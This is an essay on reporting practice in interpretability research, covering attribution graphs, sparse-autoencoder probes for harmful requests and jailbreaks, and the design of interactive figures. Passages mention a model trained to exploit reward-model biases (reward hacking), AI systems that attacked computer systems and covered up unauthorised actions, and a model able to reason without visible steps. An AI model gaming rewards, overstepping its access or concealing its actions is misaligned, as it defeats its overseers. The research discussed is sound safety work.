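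Without that figure, a reader who sees one clean diagram after another would assume that the method usually produces them. The figure is rough, as the team acknowledges. "Satisfying" is a judgement, and the team chose the prompts, so another group might succeed more or less often. A breakdown by type of prompt would have been even more useful. But even with a rough success rate, researchers who want to use the method know to expect several failures for each success.

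The team also reports how the graphs differ from the model. It built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in Claude's MLP blocks. Where the replacement differs from the original, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The team held the attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. It then removed the less important parts of each graph and grouped the remaining features by hand. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, which the team tested by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

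Some of those tests were easier to pass than they looked. The team's interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain this where they introduce the interventions, and say that they put most weight on changes in the model's output. They refer readers to a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, for the technical causes of the method's failures. This division seems sensible, since most readers need to know that a test can be trivial but few need the technical details.

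In the best-known case study, Claude appears to plan the last word of a line of poetry before it starts the line, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not always plan, which would limit the scope of the claim, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words, which would be a weakness of the method. The researchers mention both possibilities because they can't tell which is right.

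Another case study concerns a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers had found features that represented these biases, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But the path through these features was quite weak, and several stronger paths bypassed them. The paper reports all of this, which makes the explanation less elegant but stops readers from concluding that the model has only one mechanism for its biases.

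Lindsey and colleagues say that a failure to find problems with their method would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed them. For safety, this is the most useful limitation in the paper, because it tells a developer how to use a negative result, which a general warning that the method is imperfect would not do.

### Reporting a hypothesis that failed

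In the poetry study, Claude had written a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". The team first expected that Claude had improvised the rhyme, with features for rhyme and features for meaning combining at the end of the second line to select the word. Instead, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. Intervening on these planning features at the line break changed the final word, while doing so at other positions had no effect.

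The paper reports the dropped hypothesis in only a sentence or two. Most readers would also have guessed improvisation, so they learn why that guess is wrong and that the researchers hadn't gone looking for planning.

Sometimes a failed hypothesis is a project's main result. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and reasoned that if the method was ever going to be useful for ambitious goals, it should already make something possible that simpler tools couldn't do.

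The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, including when the request came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the team compared ordinary linear probes, which could use all of the activations, with probes limited to one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the ordinary probes to pick up accidental cues in the training examples, and thought probes based on a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

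The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts were decoys that paired harmful text with a harmless task. In training, for example, the model had to count the words in the text, and in the test it had to repeat the text in capitals.

The ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the new ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

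Smith and colleagues then suspected that the features were poor because the autoencoders had never been trained on the model's side of a conversation, so they trained the autoencoders further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new prompts, so the autoencoder was discarding information that helps probes generalize.

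The report also includes a fact that favours the autoencoders, though omitting it would have made the negative result look cleaner. In an early version of the experiment, one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two classes turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same false cue. Smith and colleagues say this makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, though they think they could have found the problem in other ways.

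The team was less certain about the cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even perfect features wouldn't help much. The autoencoder may also have learned the relevant features badly, missed some of them, or represented the accidental cues just as well as the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true and said that, in hindsight, they were more confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

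Even so, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other topics, while keeping the autoencoders as a tool. They said that the probing results alone would not have justified this change, but that other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of the report. He thought a sparse probe might not generalise much better even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts humans can understand. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so the result counted against interpretability in general more than against sparse autoencoders. He was grateful for the experiment, but thought researchers had been choosing tasks where interpretability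 was unlikely to be useful.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that they had changed plans based on the evidence as a whole, and that a method with good features should not have lost by so much. He agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks, and found it awkward to announce a broad change of mind alongside just one of the experiments behind it. Marks later conceded that many people had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's features, and that these people did have a lot to reconsider.

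Marks's objection is convincing about the single experiment, and the report's own list of possible causes partly supports it. It's less convincing against the decision to change direction, which needed only a judgement about the best use of the team's time. Publishing the experiment and the decision separately, each with its own evidence, might have avoided much of the argument. Still, the moderator who selected the post for wider attention on the Alignment Forum praised the combination, as well as the team's calibration about how much to conclude.

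Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They first published a blog post on their early results, then a second, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, with an opening summary that describes the results as "now substantially more negative". They describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform well, which makes the admission more credible. Because the change appears in the opening lines, someone who read only the first post can quickly learn that it is out of date.

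### Errors found after publication

The dispute over *A Toy Model of Universality* shows how a published explanation can be wrong even though its predictions came true. In that paper, Chughtai, Nanda and a colleague trained small networks on group operations. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two of its elements into another. One element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. Examples include the numbers modulo 113 with addition and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

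*A Toy Model of Universality* explained the networks with representation theory, which turns each element of a group into a matrix so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. This was a natural extension of the earlier work on modular addition, because a rotation is also a matrix. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, offered a rival explanation based on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a larger one. Every subgroup divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects leave the fifth object in place. These 24 form a subgroup, and its five cosets sort all the rearrangements by where the fifth object ends up. A network could combine facts like this to find the answer without multiplying matrices.

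The explanations based on representation theory and on cosets are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. In the simplest case, every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. Representation theory labels even rearrangements +1 and odd ones −1 and multiplies the labels, while the coset description records which of two blocks a rearrangement belongs to. A neuron that distinguishes even from odd fits both descriptions equally well. More generally, any quantity that depends only on the coset can be rewritten as a combination of entries from the matrices of representation theory. A researcher who expects those matrices will therefore find traces of them, whether or not the network multiplies anything.

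This overlap helps to explain why the evidence seemed to confirm the algorithm Nanda had predicted. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he concludes that even complex predictions can come true for the wrong reasons. Authors who report a successful prediction should therefore include a sentence on which other explanations would have predicted the same thing. That would have been hard in this case, because apparently nobody on the team had thought of the rival explanation.

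The third study that Lan and colleagues describe fitted both explanations into one framework, so the original paper was not simply refuted. A good correction would therefore specify which statements still hold. Representation theory does help to describe these networks, but the claim about the algorithm they use needs revising. Nanda described the mistake two years after the paper, in a post of general writing advice that someone looking up group operations is unlikely to find. Lan and colleagues would like a shared platform that keeps such critiques with the original work. In the meantime, authors can add a dated note to the preprint and the code, with a link to the later papers.

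Sometimes later work overturns the interpretation of an observation but not the observation itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits evidence that had persuaded much of the field, including him, that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of neurons. This idea, called superposition, is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. He now attributes this to problems in the network's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

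Cammarata identifies the old evidence, includes himself among those who misread it, and explains that if he is right, researchers could study neurons directly without first untangling them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Readers can distinguish his result for InceptionV1, a single well-studied network, from his much broader optimism about language models with up to trillions of parameters.

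### Giving up a research goal

A team can also give up a goal without having refuted anything. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

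Lindsey first explains why a change of direction is urgent. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. These would be good reasons to change direction even if the old programme had been going well.

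Lindsey also addresses the failed goal, saying that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The biology paper had already given some evidence of this. Its success rate was about a quarter, and its most consistent finding was that the mechanisms were complicated even for simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues thought that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully. Tools that translate activations into text, such as the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, have been more tractable. But Lindsey also states a limitation of the new programme, which is that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

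The Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

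Two leading teams have changed course, which is good evidence about what experienced researchers consider worthwhile but weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata argues that the prospects are better than people had feared. When researchers announce such a change, they can help readers by separating what they tried without success from what they stopped doing because something else mattered more. Otherwise a newcomer may avoid a promising problem because they assume someone has shown it to be hopeless.

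### The practical knowledge that papers leave out

Even a candid limitations section leaves out much of what researchers learned. Nanda is irritated that researchers get credit in a standard paper only for what they can defend rigorously, because he thinks many of a project's most valuable insights are tacit. These include how to get a method working, how experiments went wrong, and which settings to use when repeating them. He would also like to read about what researchers misunderstood for months before it suddenly made sense, and about intuitions they believe but can't fully defend.

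Nanda suggests putting all this in Appendix A or in an accompanying blog post, where authors can write as freely as they like. The companion post on the indirect object circuit, for example, explained how an ablation had misled the team. Few people read appendices, as Nanda acknowledges, but those who do are often trying to build on the work.

The DeepMind report on sparse autoencoders contains many details of this kind. The team tried training the autoencoders on chat data from scratch, fine-tuning existing ones, and resetting some of the features before fine-tuning. The choice made little difference to the probes, so they recommend fine-tuning, which is the easiest. Layer 20 gave the most reliable results. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt usually worked best, but reading the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps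 because the model gathers the relevant information there. The team also left out some of the longer jailbreaks only because these slowed down their experiments.

The team also notes that the usual interpretability score for an autoencoder averages over all its features, so a feature that is always active counts no more than one that hardly ever is. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could score very well even if nearly all its features stood for specific pairs of words and a few uninterpretable ones did most of the reconstruction. The team recommends also weighting features by how often they are active. This is a small point, but it could save another group from choosing the wrong autoencoder.

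Informal results should be labeled as such, or readers may cite a hunch as a finding. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) ask readers to treat the contents like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. An earlier progress update from Google DeepMind described its replications and negative results as work that didn't yet meet the team's bar for a paper. Besides labeling the whole document, authors could mark which items they measured, which they saw once or twice, and which are guesses, since these are easy to confuse a year later.

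### Does candour cost acceptance?

Nanda's uncertainty on this point is reasonable, because what interpretability researchers report about it is mostly experience, and it points in both directions.

Nanda thinks that reviewers undervalue negative results and favour work that doesn't seriously challenge their existing beliefs. His impression deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement. The formal evidence he cites is an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, in which two separate sets of reviewers assessed some of the same papers and, in his view, agreed poorly. The experiment measured how consistent the decisions were, so it doesn't show whether reviewers punish candour. It suggests that authors shouldn't conclude much from a single rejection of a candid paper.

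Some cases are encouraging. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025, even though its abstract says that the main result was negative. The chairs who handled the indirect object paper by Wang and colleagues wanted more critical discussion of its limitations. But readers mostly see accepted papers, so these cases don't show how often conferences reject equally good negative results.

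A proper test of how candour affects a paper's chances of acceptance would randomly assign reviewers one of two versions of the same paper, identical except that one discusses its weaknesses frankly. It would need to test different kinds of candour separately. A negative headline result changes what the paper is about and could plausibly reduce its chances. A dropped hypothesis in an appendix probably makes no difference, because few reviewers will read it. The effect is hard to predict when a paper admits a serious weakness in the evidence for a positive claim, because a reviewer might reward the honesty or simply cite the weakness as a reason to reject.

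Nanda advises people who need publications to do the best science they can for most of the project, then present it in the most conference-friendly way. If this makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo the changes before posting it publicly. That's reasonable for framing, such as how much to emphasise novelty. But it would be a mistake to apply it to a known weakness, because reviewers would lack information they need to judge the claim.

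Authors can improve their chances by testing a weakness before they disclose it. Nanda finds a bold paper incredibly exciting if its authors anticipated the flaw he was looking for and have good evidence that it doesn't undermine the claim. In the earlier autoencoder example, the team could repeat its main experiment with a second autoencoder that reconstructs the activations more accurately and, if the same features turn up, report that in the limitations paragraph too.

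## What can figures show, and when is an interactive one worth building?

Many readers look at a paper's figures and little else. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* therefore recommends, only half jokingly, spending about as much time on the figures as on the entire main text. Figures can overstate a result as easily as sentences can, and they have less room for caveats.

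### Static figures

Nanda asks exactly what the reader should learn from a figure before choosing how to plot the data. Many researchers instead feed an experiment's output into standard plotting software and write a caption for whatever comes out.

Suppose a team has patched the direct path from each of GPT-2 small's attention heads to the output and measured how much this changes the logit difference. The natural plot is a grid of coloured squares, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The grid works well for showing that only a few heads affect the answer directly, because most squares are pale and a few stand out. But it would barely help readers see that other heads take over when the name movers are ablated. A pair of bars for each backup head, with its contribution before and after the ablation, would show this at a glance.

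Some heads push towards the correct name and others against it, so the values in this grid lie on both sides of zero. On a colour scale that runs from the lowest value to the highest, a head with no effect may appear mid-green, and readers can't tell a weak push in one direction from a weak push in the other. Nanda recommends making zero white, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. If all the values are positive, he suggests white at zero and the darkest shade at the maximum. He also warns against using red and green to convey important information, since about 4% of people are red-green colour-blind. It also helps to make the scale symmetric, so that equally strong effects look equally dark, and to use the same scale for any two grids that readers will compare.

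In a line plot, authors can draw the most important lines in a dark colour and fade the rest. To show that the modular addition circuit forms before the network appears to grok, they could make restricted loss and excluded loss dark and the ordinary training and test losses pale, with light shading over the period when the ordinary losses barely move.

Nanda wants a caption to give the context, the intended interpretation and the key technical details. Ideally, someone could understand the result from the figure and caption alone, though he calls this ambitious. "Effect of attention heads on logit difference" is a typical caption that falls well short. A better one for the grid might read:

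*Change in GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name when we patch each attention head's direct path to the output, averaged over our template sentences. Red means that the preference falls, so the head normally supports the right answer. Blue means that it rises. Five heads stand out, three name movers (red) and two negative name movers (blue). Heads that act only through other heads appear white.*

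Without the last sentence, a reader would likely take white to mean "unimportant" and dismiss the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers.

For the first figure, Nanda suggests either combining several key graphs or drawing a diagram of the main idea, something that would catch people's eye at the top of a social media thread. He says a good diagram was critical to explaining the algorithm in the grokking paper. A diagram of the indirect object circuit could show the sentence about Mary and John, with arrows between the words for the three main steps.

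Diagrams like this are the figures most likely to mislead. A plot has axes, and its points usually scatter enough to show that the result is uncertain. But a diagram's boxes and arrows look the same whether the evidence for them is strong or weak.

### How a full attribution graph becomes a clean diagram

Attribution graphs are a good example because Ameisen and colleagues document each step from the raw graph to the published drawing. They gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In their diagram, which most readers could follow in under a minute, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and all three meet at the output.

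In the raw graph, every active feature at every position in the text is a node, and every influence of one node on another is an edge. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team reduces the graph in several steps.

1. For each node, they take the absolute size of every incoming edge and scale these sizes so that they add up to 1. An edge of 0.6 then means that 60% of the input to a node comes from one source.
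2. They calculate each node's influence on the output along all possible paths, multiplying the edges along a path and adding up the paths. If the output gets 60% of its input from feature X, and X gets half of its own from feature Z, then Z has an influence of 0.3 through X.
3. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until these account for about 80% of the total.
4. They do something similar for the edges, keeping those responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence.
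5. They sort related features into groups by hand. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. All that matters here is that the word starts with D, so they become one box.
6. They choose which groups to draw.

The automatic steps typically leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. They chose values that keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

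The 80% is a share of the total influence, added up over all the nodes, and doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the model's behaviour. A separate measure, completeness, is how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and words that are still in the graph. Anything pruned counts as missing, and so do the error nodes. The table shows the results of pruning the graph for another acronym by different amounts.

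| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the graph accounts for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt. On a different prompt's graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so a paper that reports only one number has to name the measure.

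Neither measure applies to the diagram that readers see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to test how much their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Leaving these out is sensible, but a reader who has just seen a completeness score of 0.70 will naturally apply it to the diagram beside it, whose own score is unknown and presumably lower.

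The features in a box can also be less alike than its label suggests. In a graph of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the team grouped several kinds of feature under Jordan. Some respond to "Michael" or to other celebrities, and one responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The team openly says it includes such features if they share the aspect that matters for the prompt, but readers couldn't guess this from the label.

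Labels can also be wrong. When the team studied addition, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had mislabelled several features by looking only at example texts. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it actually detects a 6 and a 9 being added. They point out that mistakes must be far more common for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal, where no such plot exists.

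The diagram also leaves out attention. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the "DAG" graph, and the team suspects this is because it mainly affects where the model attends. Sometimes this omission removes the whole explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier mention, which is the interesting question.

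### What to put in the caption

A caption for a simplified graph should tell readers which parts came from an algorithm and which from the authors' judgement. For a graph with the default pruning, it could read as follows. The node count and completeness score come from the table, and I have invented the other numbers:

*Simplified attribution graph for one prompt, computed on a replacement model. Automatic pruning left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. We sorted 31 of them into eight groups by hand and omitted the rest, including features that recognise acronyms. We haven't measured how much the eight groups explain on their own. The graph takes attention patterns as given. Suppressing a group in the original model had the predicted effect on the output for six of the eight. The full graph is online.*

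This is long for a caption. If space is short, the details can move to the text, but the caption should keep the fact that the authors grouped and selected the features by hand.

Figures of interventions also need to state how the interventions were chosen. In the "DAG" experiments, the team reversed the activation of each group of features instead of just switching it off, and did so over the range of layers where this had the largest effect on the output. Some groups still had little effect. The single feature for an A in the second position hardly mattered until the team suppressed it five times as strongly. These choices are defensible because the features capture a mechanism incompletely, but the resulting figure shows the largest effects the team found.

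### A messier picture of a known mechanism

Diagrams look different when researchers skip the grouping. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to GPT-2 small on a task that Michael Hanna and two colleagues had partly reverse-engineered in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. Hanna and his colleagues had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. They plotted each neuron as a heatmap, with the starting year on one axis and the predicted year on the other, and the boundary between promotion and suppression moved with the starting year.

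Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an attribution graph for that one prompt and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers. Its researchers state that they then chose some with especially clear or interesting interpretations. Many were relevant to the task, but the overall picture was less clean than the original. One influential feature promoted smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was most active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

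Two standard displays of the same feature disagreed in Goodfire's work, so a figure that uses only one can mislead. The heatmap for the feature that most strongly promoted the answer 18 showed that it promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, including 62 after 90, which is wrong. In ordinary text, however, the feature was active before the larger years in a sequence, so if Goodfire had published only the example texts, readers would have seen what looked like a greater-than feature.

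The researchers don't know why the displays disagree. The heatmap shows each feature in isolation, which may miss how features work together, and a selection based on many prompts might have given a cleaner picture. So the disagreement doesn't show that the method failed, and Goodfire regards the result as a broadly successful replication. However, how tidy a diagram looks can depend a lot on which display the researchers choose.

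### When the full graph is wrong too

Publishing the full graph lets readers check the pruning and grouping, but not whether the replacement model works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLP blocks with features that read from one layer and can write to every later one. This shortens the paths, making them easier to draw and understand. In their comparison, the average path from the words to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

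*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026) argues that some of these shortcuts don't exist in the model. Its main example is a tiny network built by hand, so its true mechanism is known. The network receives four values, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and checks whether both *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate this network gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A diagram of the transcoder would therefore show one step where the network takes two.

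The training objective encourages this. It penalises active features, so using another feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, while letting an already active feature write to one more layer adds little. The evidence from real language models is more tentative because nobody knows the true circuit. When the researchers studied how a small Gemma model recites a software licence, separate transcoders for each layer suggested that general grammatical features helped, while the cross-layer version suggested almost pure memorisation, and either explanation could be right.

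Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version of the problem themselves. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another across layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If a claim depends on how many steps a model takes, authors should build the graph both ways and print both results. The risk is smaller when the claim depends only on which concepts matter.

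### Distill

Interactive figures let readers explore the data behind a drawing like these, and the people who made them popular in interpretability began well before attribution graphs existed. In March 2017, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain launched Distill, an online journal for machine learning research. Michael Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, announced the launch on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator and complained that academic journals barely used the web. He hoped that Distill's articles would combine explanation, code, data and interactive graphics, so that readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He described this as an ideal, and the first articles explained existing techniques, such as attention and a popular method for visualizing high-dimensional data.

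The journal Distill required outstanding communication, which "often, but not always" meant interactive media. Reviewers also checked for a claim-evidence gap, meaning a mismatch between the high-level description of the work and its results. The reviews of published articles were public, and readers could raise problems after publication. If the authors ignored a serious problem, the journal could display it in the article's margin.

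The journal warned authors that an article often needed more than 100 hours of writing and illustration. Its editors, who were volunteers with other jobs, spent over 50 hours on some of the early submissions, helping with diagrams, style and structure, which they said was comparable to writing a short article themselves.

In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which became indefinite. Distill (2021) gives several reasons. Editors had to coach authors closely and then decide whether to reject their articles. Their help often came too late to change an article's foundations. The editors also wrote a fair number of the articles. This looked corrupt to some critics, even though someone else handled those decisions, so the editors held back several of their own articles. As the volunteers burned out, reviewing became slow and ordinary.

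They had also expected that the recognition of a journal would encourage people to write such articles, but concluded that the real obstacles were the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills required. They now recommended self-publishing most articles on a website, and they left their template free to use. Olah and Carter went on to work on the Transformer Circuits thread, which is probably the journal's closest successor.

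### Figures that readers can search

The thread's interactive figures have a narrower purpose than Nielsen's ideal. They mostly let readers look up things the authors didn't choose to print.

The simplest interactive figure is a feature browser. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer, and put links for browsing all of them at the top of the page. A printed paper might have room for a dozen features, and readers would have to trust that these were typical. A browser lets readers check by opening features that aren't discussed in the text.

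A good browser also shows more than the strongest examples. In *Circuit Tracing*, the display for each feature includes texts that activate it strongly, moderately and barely at all. Readers can therefore see when a label that fits the top five examples fits few of the others, which can happen because weak activations often have several unrelated meanings.

Few readers will pick examples truly at random, so it helps if the authors do the sampling. Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly sampled features for each of their two models. If a quarter of all features made no sense, a random sample of ten would still contain only sensible ones about 6% of the time, while for a sample of 50 the chance is below one in a million. They also link to whole graphs for a random sample of the 260 ordinary pieces of text they used for evaluation. Readers can compare these with the case studies and judge how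 unusual the successes were.

A graph viewer helps with a different kind of cherry-picking, the choice of what to draw from a single graph. Readers can click on a node to see what influenced it, open every feature inside a group, or make their own groups. They can look for strong paths that the simplified diagram omits, and they may find that error nodes dominate the graph. The team published one such graph, for a disguised request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

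Readers still see only the prompts the authors chose, unless they can generate graphs themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for generating them on popular open models, with a viewer hosted by Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability tools and data. With the library, *circuit-tracer*, readers can also change a feature's activation and see how the output changes. A reader who suspects that an example works only because of its wording can reword the prompt and test it. For Claude, readers have to rely on the graphs Anthropic publishes, because outsiders can't access the model's internals.

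Neuronpedia gives individual features and graphs their own pages, so a critic can link to the exact feature they think is mislabelled. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a viewer it released in June 2026 covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The site already had natural language autoencoders and has since added the Jacobian lens. In April 2026 it began offering graphs with interpretable attention for one small Qwen model, which help explain why a feature attends to one position rather than another. These graphs address the Aunt Sally problem, but so far only where someone has trained the necessary components.

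None of these tools reveals every kind of selection. Readers can't find an analysis that the authors ran and dropped, or a model on which the method failed, unless the authors upload it. If the viewer sorts features by how interpretable they are, most visitors will see only the best. Authors can reduce this problem by adding a button that opens a random feature.

### Does interaction help readers?

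There is little direct evidence on when an interactive figure is worth building. *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020) draws on research from education, journalism and visualisation to identify five things interactive articles can do: connect people with data, make systems playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise the reading and reduce the mental effort it takes. These are possible benefits, and the paper doesn't establish how often actual articles deliver them.

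Fred Hohman told Storybench that techniques from interactive journalism give "a moderate boost" to how much readers remember. That seems plausible for news stories, but it may not apply to interpretability papers, because their specialist readers are already motivated and need to judge whether a feature has the right label, not just remember what they read.

In the thesis *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen (2021) also thinks that interaction can improve learning by making readers more active. But Conlen says that authors get little guidance on effective design, partly because there is little evidence about how people use these articles in practice. Authors who build an interactive figure therefore have to rely mostly on their own taste.

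In an interview, Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen described a meeting of Anthropic's interpretability team where somebody asked who had joined at least partly because one of the group's papers had been so compelling. Everyone raised a hand. This suggests that beautiful articles can attract researchers to a field, which is a real benefit. It isn't evidence that they help people judge claims, and the people who found the articles confusing or unconvincing were presumably not in the room.

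It wouldn't be hard to test directly how well a browser helps readers check claims. Researchers could take a paper, give one feature the wrong label, and randomly assign readers to a version with a browser or a version with a printed random sample. They would then count how many readers in each group noticed the mistake, and how many in the first group opened the browser. I'd guess the printed sample would do nearly as well, since it takes readers less effort.

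### What interactive figures cost

The main drawback of making figures used to be the labour. Ameisen told Latent Space that the team drew each simplified diagram individually, first on a whiteboard and then by laying out boxes and arrows in code, and that he had spent a good deal of time aligning arrows. Colleagues with long experience of data visualisation built tools that let the other researchers make their own diagrams. The less polished graph viewer took even more work than the diagrams, but the team used it every day for research, so publishing it took comparatively little extra work.

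He thought these papers weren't typical, because the team published a large methods paper and about ten case studies at once. Once the tools existed, a later update on one case, with new experiments and a diagram, took perhaps a few days. He also said that other groups don't need to do as much and can use the free viewer. Goodfire used it for its replication.

Interactive figures also fail for some readers. Goodfire's graph doesn't work on phones, where visitors see a suggestion to use a computer. Many other readers will never click, so if the main evidence appears only after a click, they will judge the claim without it.

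Interactive figures are also harder to preserve than static ones. A PDF from 2017 still opens, but an interactive page depends on a server, a web address, and code that browsers still support, and somebody has to maintain all of them after the authors have moved on to other work. Distill kept a copy of each published article's source files in its own collection. Authors who publish on their own should at least archive the underlying data separately from the page, so that someone else can rebuild the figure.

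Conferences and preprint servers generally expect a PDF, so authors who want to publish there need a static version of every important figure anyway. If they make the static version first, they may find that they don't need an interactive one.

### What coding agents changed

By 2026, tools took far less labour to build. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool, or getting started on research, is now often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They complain that there are so many tools that people can't find them, so they launched a shared directory.

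An agent can build a feature browser in an afternoon, which removes much of the effort that Distill's editors saw as the main obstacle. Agents help less with the other problem the editors identified, the need for both scientific and design skills, because somebody still has to decide what the reader should be able to check and whether the display is right.

The same post describes, for example, a viewer that Neuronpedia worked on with OpenAI for a small model trained only on Python code. The existing automatic labels, such as "snippets of code", were useless, so the team wrote a new labelling tool for Python. The sample programs also had comments and variable names containing words the model had never learned, which made the examples uninterpretable, so the team simplified them. Writing the viewer's code would not have revealed either problem. Even after these fixes, Lin and colleagues warn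 researchers that the release isn't fully validated.

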